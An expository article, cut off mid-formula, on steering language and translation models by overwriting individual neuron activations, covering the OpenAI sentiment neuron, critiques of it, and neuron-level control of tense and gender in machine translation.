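# Controlling NLP model outputs by setting individual neuron activations

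## Neurons, activations and what it means to set one

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. A translation model does the same for each word of a translation, with the source sentence as an extra input. The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers before it produces these probabilities. Each position in such a list is a neuron, or unit, and the number it holds at a given moment is its activation. To control the output, a researcher overwrites one or a few activations while the model runs, without changing the trained weights, and observes how the text changes.

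The practice took hold in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI made a model write positive or negative product reviews by fixing the value of a single neuron. Work on translation and gender bias followed, and since 2022 many researchers have added whole vectors to a model's internal state instead of setting neurons one at a time. The approach appeals to researchers partly for its practical uses. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a 2022 survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, lists controlling bias and removing redundant neurons among the uses of this kind of analysis. The approach also has scientific value, because a correlation between a neuron and, say, the past tense doesn't show whether the neuron does anything, and overwriting it is a direct way to find out.

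### From text to hidden states

Until about 2018 most of these models were recurrent networks, which process text one character or one word at a time. At each step the network computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the new input and the previous hidden state. The hidden state after fifty words therefore depends on all fifty.

The usual variety was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which keeps a second list beside the hidden state, the memory vector. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out the equations. For a single neuron they come to this:

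new memory = f × old memory + i × g

hidden state = o × tanh(new memory)

Here f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1. The candidate value g lies between −1 and 1, and the function tanh maps any number into that same range. The network computes the three gates and g at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. When f stays close to 1 and i stays close to 0, the memory can keep its old value for hundreds of steps. That is how an LSTM can carry a fact such as "a quotation has opened" until the closing mark arrives.

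To produce text, the network multiplies the top layer's hidden state by a matrix of weights, which gives one score for each possible next character or word. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A program draws a character or word according to these probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats. A changed activation can therefore affect later text both through the state that the network carries forward and through the different text that it receives as input. The LSTM translation models of the period joined two such networks, an encoder that produced a hidden state for each source word and a decoder that wrote the translation from those states.

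The transformer, the design behind most later language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each one a vector, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, instead of carrying a single state from step to step. In each layer, attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of information from the text's tokens. In models that generate text, this information comes only from the token itself and earlier ones. A small network called an MLP then expands each vector into a longer list of units, applies a simple non-linear function to each unit separately, and adds a compressed version of the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model computes scores from the final token's vector, and softmax turns them into next-word probabilities, as before.

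"Neuron" can mean several things. Sajjad and colleagues define it as a single dimension of the output of any component of the network. By this definition, a layer's output has 768 neurons in the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. The output of one attention head (each layer runs several in parallel) has 64, and the MLP inside each layer has 3,072 units. A number such as "neuron 300" therefore identifies a neuron only when the layer and component are also specified.

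The same ambiguity exists in an LSTM, where it affects how long a change lasts. If a researcher overwrites a neuron in the hidden state, the memory behind it keeps its old value, and the network computes the next hidden state from that memory. Unless the researcher repeats the change at every step, it affects later steps only through the gates and the candidate value. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by changing neurons only after the encoder had finished running, so their changes reached only the decoder.

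### Four ways to change a neuron

Suppose a hidden state has just three neurons, a, b and c, and the model must choose between two next words, "wonderful" and "awful". After some opening phrase the state is (0.2, −0.9, 0.5). The score of the positive word minus the score of the negative one is

s = 0.5a + 2b + 0.1c = 0.1 − 1.8 + 0.05 = −1.65

With two candidates, softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so "wonderful" has a probability of about 0.16. Nearly all of this comes from b. The table shows the result of changing b in four ways while keeping a and c fixed.

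| Intervention | b becomes | Score s | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | −1.65 | 0.16 |
| Clamping to +1 | 1 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Ablation, by setting to zero | 0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Shifting by +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Counterfactual replacement | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

Clamping overwrites the activation with a fixed value, whatever the input. Everything that b carried about this particular sentence is gone.

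Shifting adds a fixed amount, so the result still depends on the input. In a sentence where b was already 0.6, the same shift would raise it to 1.1 and the probability to 0.91, whereas clamping b to +1 gives 0.90 in both sentences. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, so a shift can produce a value, such as 1.1, that the rest of the network never received in training.

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by setting its activation either to zero or to its average over many texts. The two methods can give quite different results. If b averages −0.3 in ordinary text, ablation to the average gives a score of −0.45 and a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.54 for zeroing. Zero is a neutral value only for a neuron whose activations centre on zero. Sajjad and colleagues use "ablation" more broadly, for clamping a neuron to zero or any other fixed value when the aim is to see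 how the model's performance changes.

Counterfactual replacement sets the neuron to the value it would have had on a different input. The 0.6 in the table comes from running the model on a second, more cheerful sentence, recording b, and copying that value into the first run. This has two advantages over picking a number by hand. The network actually produces the value, and if the two sentences differ in a single word, the researcher knows exactly which change in the input the change in activation corresponds to.

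### Encoding, use and control

Early papers tended to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a neuron encodes a property, that the model uses the neuron for that property, and that setting the neuron controls the output.

The standard evidence for encoding is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the property from activations alone. If a probe given only neuron c's activations can tell positive from negative sentences it was not trained on, then c encodes sentiment. But a probe may memorise its task. Sajjad and colleagues describe two checks that researchers use for this, and a good probe should do badly on both. One runs the probe on a network with random weights, and the other gives it a control task with arbitrary labels.

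A probe can show that a neuron encodes a property, but not that the model uses it. Say the probe on c is right every time. The weight on c is only 0.1, so flipping c from 0.5 to −0.5 moves the score from −1.65 to −1.75 and the probability from 0.16 to 0.15. The model barely uses the information. To show use, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and find that the output changes *in that property*, and by more than it does when some other neuron is changed in the same way. A general loss of quality is weaker evidence. Bau and colleagues zeroed neurons in order of an importance ranking and found that translations deteriorated much further when they started from the top. This establishes that the top neurons matter for translation, but not what each one contributes.

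A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret. If two neurons carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing. Ablating neurons in combination would address this, but as Sajjad and colleagues note, an exhaustive search over combinations is computationally intractable, and the available shortcuts can miss the relevant group.

Finally, control has to be tested on generated text. The experimenter sets the neuron, lets the model write, counts how often the output acquires the intended property, and checks what else has changed. Bau and colleagues conjectured that if a neuron matters to the model, modifying it will change translations in predictable ways, but a model can use a neuron that has little effect when modified alone. Suppose neuron b in the toy example is replaced with ten neurons, each with a weight of 0.2 and a value of −0.9. The score is still −1.65, and the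 model uses all ten, but clamping one of them to +1 raises the probability of "wonderful" only from 0.16 to 0.22. Clamping all ten raises it to 0.90. In Bau and colleagues' experiments, the procedure changed verb tense far more often than grammatical gender, and they suspected that gender was spread over more neurons.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Setting neuron c to 40 gives a score of 2.3 and a probability of 0.91, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing when the model runs normally can still control the output. Such extreme values do occur in practice. To change tense in Chinese translations, Bau and colleagues had to set a neuron to −50, about fifty times the largest magnitude that an LSTM's hidden state can reach. I would not call that result impossible to interpret, but it is better evidence of how the decoder responds to an extreme input than of how it normally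 handles tense.

### One unit or many: the state of belief before 2017

Psychologists disputed whether a single neuron should correspond to anything a person can name long before anyone tried to edit a translation by setting neuron activations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) drew the distinction between local and distributed representations that later writers adopted. In a local (or localist) representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

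They granted that local codes are easier to understand and to build, but argued that distributed codes give a network useful abilities without extra mechanisms. The network can recall an item from a partial or partly wrong description, because the connections between units fill in the rest of the pattern. It can also generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, then changing the connections for one also changes what the network predicts about the other. With one unit per animal, this happens only if the designer adds a further mechanism, such as letting activation spread between related units.

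If this picture holds for language models, setting single neurons is unlikely to work well. Each neuron would be a small part of many patterns, so changing it would have little effect on the intended property and would also affect many others.

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended localist theories of the brain, arguing that neurons with highly selective responses, such as to a single face, supported them. Plaut and McClelland replied the following year in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, making two points that also apply to artificial networks. The first is that a code is localist only relative to a set of entities. In a classic model of reading with one unit for each letter in each position, the letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several units and each unit serves many words. The second point concerns Bowers's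 distinction between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for. A study he relied on had found one neuron in 850 that responded strongly to one face out of 27, but that neuron might also have responded to faces outside the study, and nobody can test a neuron on everything. A "tense neuron" identified on a few thousand sentences might likewise respond to things those sentences didn't include.

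Evidence from language models began to appear in 2015, when Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character, some on *War and Peace* and some on the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text according to the activation of individual memory cells and found several that were easy to interpret. One started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell tracked quotations of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. These behaviours emerged from training on raw text; nobody designed them. By 2016, according to Bau and colleagues, other groups had found neurons that track length in language models and translation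 models.

This showed that a trained network need not spread everything evenly over its neurons. It was evidence of encoding rather than use, and fairly informal, since it depended on a person recognising a pattern in coloured text. Karpathy and colleagues also addressed use. Their LSTM predicted line breaks, which came about every 70 characters in the novel, clearly better than a statistical model limited to the preceding 20 characters, so the network as a whole must have kept some record of its position in the line. They thought the line-length cell looked well suited to this job, but they had only its appearance to go on, because they never changed a cell to see whether the line breaks moved.

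## 2017: one unit that tracks and steers sentiment in generated reviews

Two years after Karpathy and colleagues coloured text according to the activity of a network's memory cells, researchers at OpenAI went further and overwrote a unit while the network was writing. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted to know whether a network that only learns to predict the next character also picks up features useful for other tasks. Controlling text was not their original aim. They tested sentiment, or whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. An earlier method that learned its features from novels had done poorly on consumer reviews. They suspected this was partly because novels differ from reviews, so they trained their network on reviews.

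### A month of predicting the next byte

The training text was 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and processed the reviews once, in pieces of 256 bytes, which took about a month on four graphics processors. Radford and colleagues carried the network's state over from each piece to the next so that it could retain information for longer than 256 bytes. The finished model reached 1.12 bits per byte, meaning it gave the correct next byte a geometric average probability of about 0.46. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a packaged copy of the network, has about 86 million parameters.

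The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that Krause and colleagues had proposed in 2016. Radford and colleagues chose it because it learned faster than the ordinary kind in their trials. In an ordinary LSTM, the previous hidden state feeds directly into the gates and the candidate value. In the multiplicative version an intermediate list, m, takes its place:

m = (A × current input) ⊙ (B × previous hidden state)

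A and B are matrices of trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. The network computes f, i, o and g from the current input and m, then updates its memory in the usual way. For any given byte, "A × current input" is a fixed list of numbers that rescales the rows of B, so the network applies different effective weights to the previous hidden state when it reads an "n" than when it reads a full stop. Holding a unit at +1 to steer the output therefore affects the rest of the network differently depending on which byte the network has just read.

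### How a classifier exposed the unit

To turn the network into a sentiment classifier, Radford and colleagues let it read a whole review and took the 4,096 values in its memory vector after the last character. They applied tanh to each value, which brought it between −1 and 1, and trained a logistic regression on the results. This kind of classifier multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the review is positive. The training procedure looks for the weights that minimise

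prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The second term, called an L1 penalty, adds λ times the size of each weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the prediction error at a rate greater than λ. The more common L2 penalty adds up squared weights. It almost vanishes near zero, so it tends to leave many small weights in place. Radford and colleagues preferred L1 because it worked better when they had few labelled examples.

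It also made the classifier easy to inspect. In OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers recall noticing that the classifier relied on very few units. When they looked at how much each unit contributed, one stood out. The distribution of its final values on IMDB film reviews had two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

They then dropped the other 4,095 units and classified each IMDB review by whether this unit's final value was above or below a threshold. This classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to 92.88%, which eliminated only about one in thirteen of the errors. A strong supervised method based on short word sequences had reached 91.87%, and the best system of the time 94.09%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment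 that the model retained.

An L1 penalty discourages redundancy. If two units carry the same information and one carries it more strongly, the classifier can make the same predictions with a smaller penalty by using only the stronger one. A classifier whose weights are nearly all zero therefore shows that one unit is almost sufficient for the task, but the other units may still carry the information.

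As the model processed a review, the unit's value changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and at the ends of phrases and sentences. In one review with the complaint that something "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of the local sentiment of the review.

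### Holding the unit at +1 or −1

The results so far concern how the model encodes sentiment. In the generation experiment, Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at either +1 or −1 while the model wrote each review.

That could mean fixing either the unit's memory, which they call the cell state, or its hidden state. They revised the paper for a 2018 conference. According to the caption to the samples in that version, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), they fixed the unit's hidden state "for all steps". The captions to the plots of the unit's behaviour refer instead to its cell state. They probably classified reviews with the memory and steered with the hidden state, but this isn't certain because they also use "hidden state" loosely for everything that the model carries forward.

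Fixing the hidden state at +1 sends +1 to the next-byte scores and to every unit's next update, regardless of the output gate. Fixing the memory at +1 would send o × tanh(1), where o is the output gate's value. That is at most 0.76 and falls to nearly zero whenever the gate closes. If the experimenters overwrote only the hidden state, the value they set isn't quite the one that predicts sentiment so well, because a unit can have a strongly positive memory and a hidden state close to zero.

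Radford and colleagues printed five samples for each setting. With the unit at +1, the samples included praise for a pair of trousers, a hammock and a replacement cord. One of the five is mostly nonsense about a newsletter, but includes the words "Great stuff". With the unit at −1, the samples included complaints about an empty package and a broken product. Three of these five negative samples open with praise. One begins "Great little item", followed by a complaint that the item is hard to attach to a crib. According to Radford and colleagues, every negative sample contained some negative sentences, and some also contained positive ones. They suggested that the positive sentences might reflect the training data, in which five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one.

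"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" gives no success rate and includes no samples from the model with the unit left alone. For a rough comparison based on the ratio of star ratings, suppose that the unmodified model wrote only five-star and one-star reviews, in a ratio of five to one. Five random samples would all be positive with probability (5/6)⁵, or about 0.40, so the positive samples are very weak evidence that setting the unit had an effect. Five random samples would all be negative with probability (1/6)⁵, or about 1 in 7,800. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since a favourable review can also contain a complaint, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the negative samples.

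The five negative samples are too few to show how often the method works. Even if all five count as successes, a true success rate of 55% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Radford and colleagues also didn't try the same thing with other units, so the samples don't rule out that holding a quite different unit at −1 would also make the model write negative reviews. OpenAI called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment, but the samples come from only two settings, so they don't show whether values in between produce intermediate sentiment.

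### Why one unit, and whether it appears again

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model represented sentiment in a single unit, and offered two guesses. The first was that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review. A model that tracks whether the reviewer is annoyed can better predict nearly every later adjective, so training favors tracking it. On this view, the sentiment unit is like the line-length and quotation cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found, but tracks a broader property of the text.

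The other guess was that the LSTM's update rule could explain why the network stored sentiment in one unit, rather than as the pattern over hundreds of units that Hinton and colleagues would have expected. Each unit of an LSTM has its own gates, which control how long it keeps a value and when it revises it. Sentiment has to persist across many characters and change at particular moments, and a single unit with suitable gates can do this without coordinating with others. Radford and colleagues mentioned this only briefly and did not test it, for instance by training a network without such gates.

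OpenAI proposed that the phenomenon was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict their next input. It has recurred in LSTMs trained on reviews. Radford and colleagues trained a second model, changing only how they parameterised the weights, and its best unit classified IMDB reviews with 92.42% accuracy. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) at Nvidia trained a multiplicative LSTM of the same size on the same reviews, making three passes through the data in four hours on 128 processors. Nvidia's public code, *sentiment discovery*, includes a script that by default fits a classifier to the single most relevant neuron, and another that generates text with a fixed sentiment.

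Nvidia's unit had the opposite sign from OpenAI's, with high values for negative reviews. The two results are consistent because training can produce either sign. If you reverse the sign of the weights that produce a unit's candidate value and of the weights that lead out of the unit, the unit's values change sign but the network computes exactly the same probabilities. Anyone who wants to reuse the method on a newly trained network has to find the unit again and check whether high values correspond to positive or negative sentiment.

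A sentiment unit also seems to need a lot of training data to emerge. For her bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained LSTMs on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit appeared with 0.2 million. Results improved with more reviews and with more units in the network, but her best classifier reached only about 87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard set of labelled sentences from film reviews, compared with 92% for the original model. She also looked for a unit that distinguished spam from ordinary e-mail, with mixed results, and found no unit that distinguished happy from sad song lyrics.

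Denk's results fit the guess about predictive usefulness, but a shortage of text could also explain them. She had fewer than 58,000 lyrics, far below the number of reviews at which the sentiment unit failed to appear. Her results are therefore not enough to conclude that a model develops a single unit for some concepts but not others.

### Fake reviews, and a measurement of the effect

*Image Captioning at Will* (2018) adapted the idea of a sentiment unit to image captioning. It added an extra input to an LSTM, set it to −1, 0 or 1 for negative, neutral or positive sentiment, and trained the network to write captions accordingly. This avoids having to find a unit after training, but it requires training captions with sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues trained their generator without labels and needed some only to identify which unit to hold fixed.

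In a study of online fraud, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) provided a count, which the 2017 experiment lacked. They considered an attacker who takes a genuine review and generates many fake ones with the same sentiment. One of the methods they compared held the sentiment unit of a multiplicative LSTM, built on Nvidia's code, at +1 or −1. They describe this as replacing the unit's "output values", which supports the reading that the hidden state is the value to set.

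Each model generated 20 fake reviews from each of 1,000 genuine Amazon reviews and 1,000 genuine Yelp reviews. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on genuine reviews, then checked whether each fake had the same sentiment as its original.

| Model | Amazon, same sentiment | Yelp, same sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, without extra training | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-2, with extra training on reviews | 67.0% | 67.7% |
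| Multiplicative LSTM, unit left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Multiplicative LSTM, unit held at +1 or −1 | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Holding the unit raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points on Amazon reviews, about five times the standard error of the difference, but had no detectable effect on Yelp reviews. Adelani and colleagues observed that the LSTM wrote well about food and restaurants but tended to drift into those subjects whatever the original review was about, in one case a shirt. They didn't establish whether this explains the missing effect on Yelp.

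Clamping the unit did not reliably control sentiment. Almost 30% of the generated Amazon reviews had the wrong sentiment, according to the classifier, even though the original review and the clamped unit both pushed the same way. The task was in one respect easy, since Adelani and colleagues wanted the model to continue in the tone of the text it had just read. A harder and more telling test is to start from a positive review and ask for a negative continuation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used this test on a later method, which adds a vector to the state of a transformer. It counted how many of 1,000 continuations had the desired sentiment and also scored fluency and relevance to the prompt, because a model could do well on sentiment alone by ignoring the prompt and repeating "terrible".

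In *LM-Debugger* (2022), researchers turned on five or six MLP units at a time in GPT-2 to make the model's restaurant and shop reviews positive or negative. They chose units whose contributions raised the probability of adjectives such as "superb" or "terrible". The intervention worked in every example they printed, but each continuation was at most ten tokens long, and the paper again reported no success rate.

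Adelani and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to rate the fluency of reviews on a five-point scale. Holding the unit at the edge of its range for a whole review raised the LSTM's average from 3.21 to 3.47 on Amazon and lowered it from 3.04 to 2.88 on Yelp. Genuine Amazon reviews averaged only 2.95, which may reflect how Amazon reviews are written more than how well the models write. On both datasets, holding the unit did not reduce the text to gibberish.

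### Removing the unit from the classifier

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest's *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* challenged the claim that one unit held nearly all the sentiment information. Using OpenAI's published weights, they extracted the final memory values as Radford and colleagues had. For each of four sets of reviews, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

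| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit barely changes the classifier's accuracy. On SST, accuracy rises by 0.11 percentage points, or about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted each of the other units in turn, the largest improvement, to 92.15%, came from removing a unit that is hardly better than chance by itself. Because that improvement is larger than the one from removing the sentiment unit, changes of this size are probably noise, and the paper's inference that the sentiment unit can hinder classification is too strong.

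Their other comparison is more damaging to the original claim. They trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment unit, so information about sentiment must be widespread in the network. The comparison favors these classifiers because each has 100 weights to adjust. It takes about 100 ordinary units to match the sentiment unit, so sentiment is still far more concentrated in that unit than in others. On IMDB, which Radford and colleagues used for the single-unit test, the unit alone scores within a point of the full network.

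The two sets of results are compatible because "almost all the information" can mean two things. The sentiment unit is nearly sufficient for classifying long reviews, as Radford and colleagues found, but the network also stores sentiment elsewhere. The L1 classifier could never have shown that sentiment was stored only in that unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness in using the network's final state. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence lowered accuracy with all 4,096 units from 91.76% to 52.17%, roughly what one would get by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. A single added word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to between 50% and 54%. When they averaged each unit's values over the whole text instead of using its final value, accuracy on the unmodified SST sentences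 was lower, at 88.03%, but the extra word did not reduce it.

This fits a running estimate of local sentiment. Such an estimate is poorly suited to a classifier, which should judge the whole text, but may be useful in a generator, which mainly has to predict the tone of the next few words. It also suggests another explanation for the praise in the "negative" samples. Once the model has written "Great little item", all its units except the controlled one can still respond to those words, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that many of them carry sentiment. Some may therefore push towards praise while the sentiment unit pushes towards complaint. Radford and colleagues attribute the praise to the surplus of five-star reviews in the training data. Both explanations could be true, and neither has been tested.

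### What the deletion leaves open

Donnelly and Roegiest found plenty of sentiment information outside the sentiment unit, but this does not refute the steering experiment's evidence that the unit can control what the network writes. They deleted the unit only from the classifier's input. The network still read each review with the unit intact, and at every character the unit's hidden state fed into the updates of the others. Some of the sentiment information they found in other units may have passed through the sentiment unit. To find out how much, they would have had to hold the unit at zero or at its average while the network was reading, and then train the classifier on the remaining units.

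They also generated no text. Zeroing this unit during generation may change the reviews very little, because the other units hold so much sentiment information. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual ways of masking emotion neurons still have counterintuitive effects in current models. Clamping the unit, by contrast, shifts the next-byte scores even if other units hold the same information, and the result depends on the size of that shift relative to everything else that affects the scores. The Amazon figures from Adelani and colleagues suggest that the shift is large enough to influence a review's sentiment but not to determine it.

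A direct test would take little work because OpenAI published the weights. It would involve generating several thousand reviews from the same openings with the unit left alone, held at its average, and held at a range of values from −1 to +1, then repeating this with a few dozen other units for comparison. Adelani and colleagues compared the network with and without this unit clamped, but they did not clamp any other unit, so even their positive result on Amazon reviews doesn't show that this unit controls sentiment better than others would.

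## 2018–2019: changing tense, number and gender in machine translation

A translated sentence is easier to score than a generated review, because the source sentence determines what the translation should say. If overwriting a neuron causes a past-tense English verb to be translated into the present tense in Spanish, a program can detect and count the change. Bau and colleagues used this approach to measure how often overwriting one to five neurons changed the tense, number or gender of a translated word. They released the work as a preprint in 2018 and published it at a conference in 2019.

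They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language. The other three were auto-encoders, which reproduce the English sentence they read. Within each group, the three models learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. Each model had two layers of 500 units, and the experiments concern the top layer of the encoder. A small network processed the letters of each word to produce the input, so the models could use endings such as "-ed".

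The decoder in these models receives the encoder's hidden states through attention. Before writing each word, it computes a weight for every source word and takes the weighted average of their hidden states. When it is about to write the verb, most of the weight normally falls on the English verb. Changing a neuron's activation only at that source word therefore mainly affects the words that translate it.

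### Neurons that independently trained models share

Radford and colleagues had needed labelled reviews to find their sentiment unit. Bau and colleagues wanted a search that needed no labels. They reasoned that if separately trained models all need a certain piece of information, each should develop a neuron for it, and those neurons should rise and fall together on the same text. All 18 encoders take English as input, so it is possible to run them on the same sentences and compare their neurons word by word. The score for neuron i of model m is

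MaxCorr(i, m) = the largest |ρ(neuron i of model m, neuron j of model m′)|, over every neuron j of every other model m′

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between two neurons' activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. With 18 models, each neuron can be matched with any of 8,500 others. The formula uses the absolute value of the correlation because training can produce the same neuron with either sign.

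They also tried three other rankings. MinCorr finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and scores the neuron by the weakest of those matches, so neurons that recur in every model rank higher. LinReg scores a neuron by how well it can be predicted from all 500 neurons of another model, so a neuron can score well even if the other model spreads its information over many neurons. SVCCA finds directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that correlate across models, and ranks these instead of individual neurons.

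To check whether the top of each ranking matters for translation, they zeroed neurons after the encoder had run and measured the fall in BLEU. This is the usual automatic score for translations, and it measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in a human reference translation. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that match the reference, then

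BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. With shares of 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25 and a penalty of 1, the score is about 42.

In an English–Spanish model, zeroing a tenth of the layer, the 50 neurons ranked highest by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons reduced it by only 2 to 3. Each model thus tends to need the information it shares with the others. With SVCCA, removing five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. This was an early hint that changing directions can have more effect than changing neurons, although the comparison is not quite fair, since removing a direction alters every neuron that contributes to it.

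Most of the top neurons had little to do with grammar. One of them, neuron 464, tracks a word's position in the sentence, which accounts for 92% of the variance in its activation. Thirteen of the top 20 neurons ranked by MinCorr track position. A neuron can therefore be important to a translation model without being useful for changing a verb's tense.

A few grammatical neurons did appear in the MaxCorr top 20. Neuron 120 responds to plural nouns. Neuron 269 is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", which have feminine translations in Spanish, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", which have masculine ones. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the encoder can only have learned this distinction because it was trained together with a decoder that outputs Spanish.

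### A neuron that follows verb tense

The tense neuron that Bau and colleagues describe most fully is in one of the English–Arabic models. Its activation is positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls", and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed". A simple classifier using only this neuron predicted tense with an F1 score of 0.66, up from 0.56 in their preprint. F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

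The neuron's activation is also negative on "held", which has no "-ed" ending. Bau and colleagues inferred that the neuron depends on context as well as on parts of words. The inference is weak, because "held" is never a present-tense form and its spelling alone would be enough to identify it. The activation is weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", which, like "recalls", end in "s".

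They then looked for this neuron's closest match in each of the other 17 models and tested how well each match predicted tense.

| Models | Correlation with the tense neuron | F1 for tense |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (the other two) | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.62 |
| Spanish | 0.56, −0.36, −0.22 | 0.59, 0.46, 0.26 |
| French | 0.48, −0.58, −0.69 | 0.46, 0.61, 0.60 |
| Russian | −0.39, 0.29, −0.50 | 0.54, 0.08, 0.52 |
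| Chinese | −0.51, −0.18, −0.30 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.28 |
| Auto-encoders | −0.03, −0.19, −0.33 | 0, 0, 0.51 |

In seven of the other 14 translation models, the neuron that best matched the tense neuron was also the best tense predictor among all 500 neurons. Matches in the Chinese models are weaker on average, and Chinese does not usually mark tense. Two of the auto-encoders have no close match, and in the first, no neuron's correlation with the tense neuron is stronger than 0.03 in either direction. Bau and colleagues concluded that tense emerges in models that translate but not in those that only copy. This makes sense, since a model can copy "supported" without representing its tense, but has to choose between *apoyó* and *apoya* to translate it into Spanish. The third auto-encoder doesn't fit this conclusion. Its match is the best tense neuron in that model and, with an F1 of 0.51, a better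 one than several translation models have. The conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three auto-encoders.

### Overwriting a neuron at one word

One motive for trying to control translations was gender bias. In September 2018 Google Translate rendered the Turkish for "doctor" and "nurse", in sentences whose pronoun has no gender, as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". If the correct gender is known from elsewhere, it would be useful to be able to impose it. Bau and colleagues called their experiment a modest step in that direction. It had six steps:

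1. A tagging program labels the words of the English sentences and of their reference translations with tense, number or gender.
2. An alignment program, which had learned from two million UN sentences, links each English word to the word that translates it.
3. For every neuron in the encoder, the experimenters fit a Gaussian mixture model. For tense, this amounts to one bell curve for the neuron's activations on words with a past-tense translation and another for words with a present-tense translation. The prediction for any word is the tense whose curve is higher at that word's activation. The experimenters then rank the neurons by how well they predict.
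4. The encoder processes a sentence as usual. At each word whose property they want to change, the experimenters replace the activations of the top k neurons with a fixed value, α.
5. The decoder writes a translation from the altered hidden states.
6. The programs tag the new translation and align it with the English. The change counts as a success if the English word now corresponds to a word with the desired property.

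Step 3 selects neurons that predict a property of the translation, whereas the F1 scores above are for the tense of the English verb. Gender had to be a property of the translation because English nouns don't have grammatical gender. The six steps don't use the unsupervised rankings, so the experiment doesn't test whether the neurons that matter most when erased are also the best for control.

The value in step 4 comes from the formula

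α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

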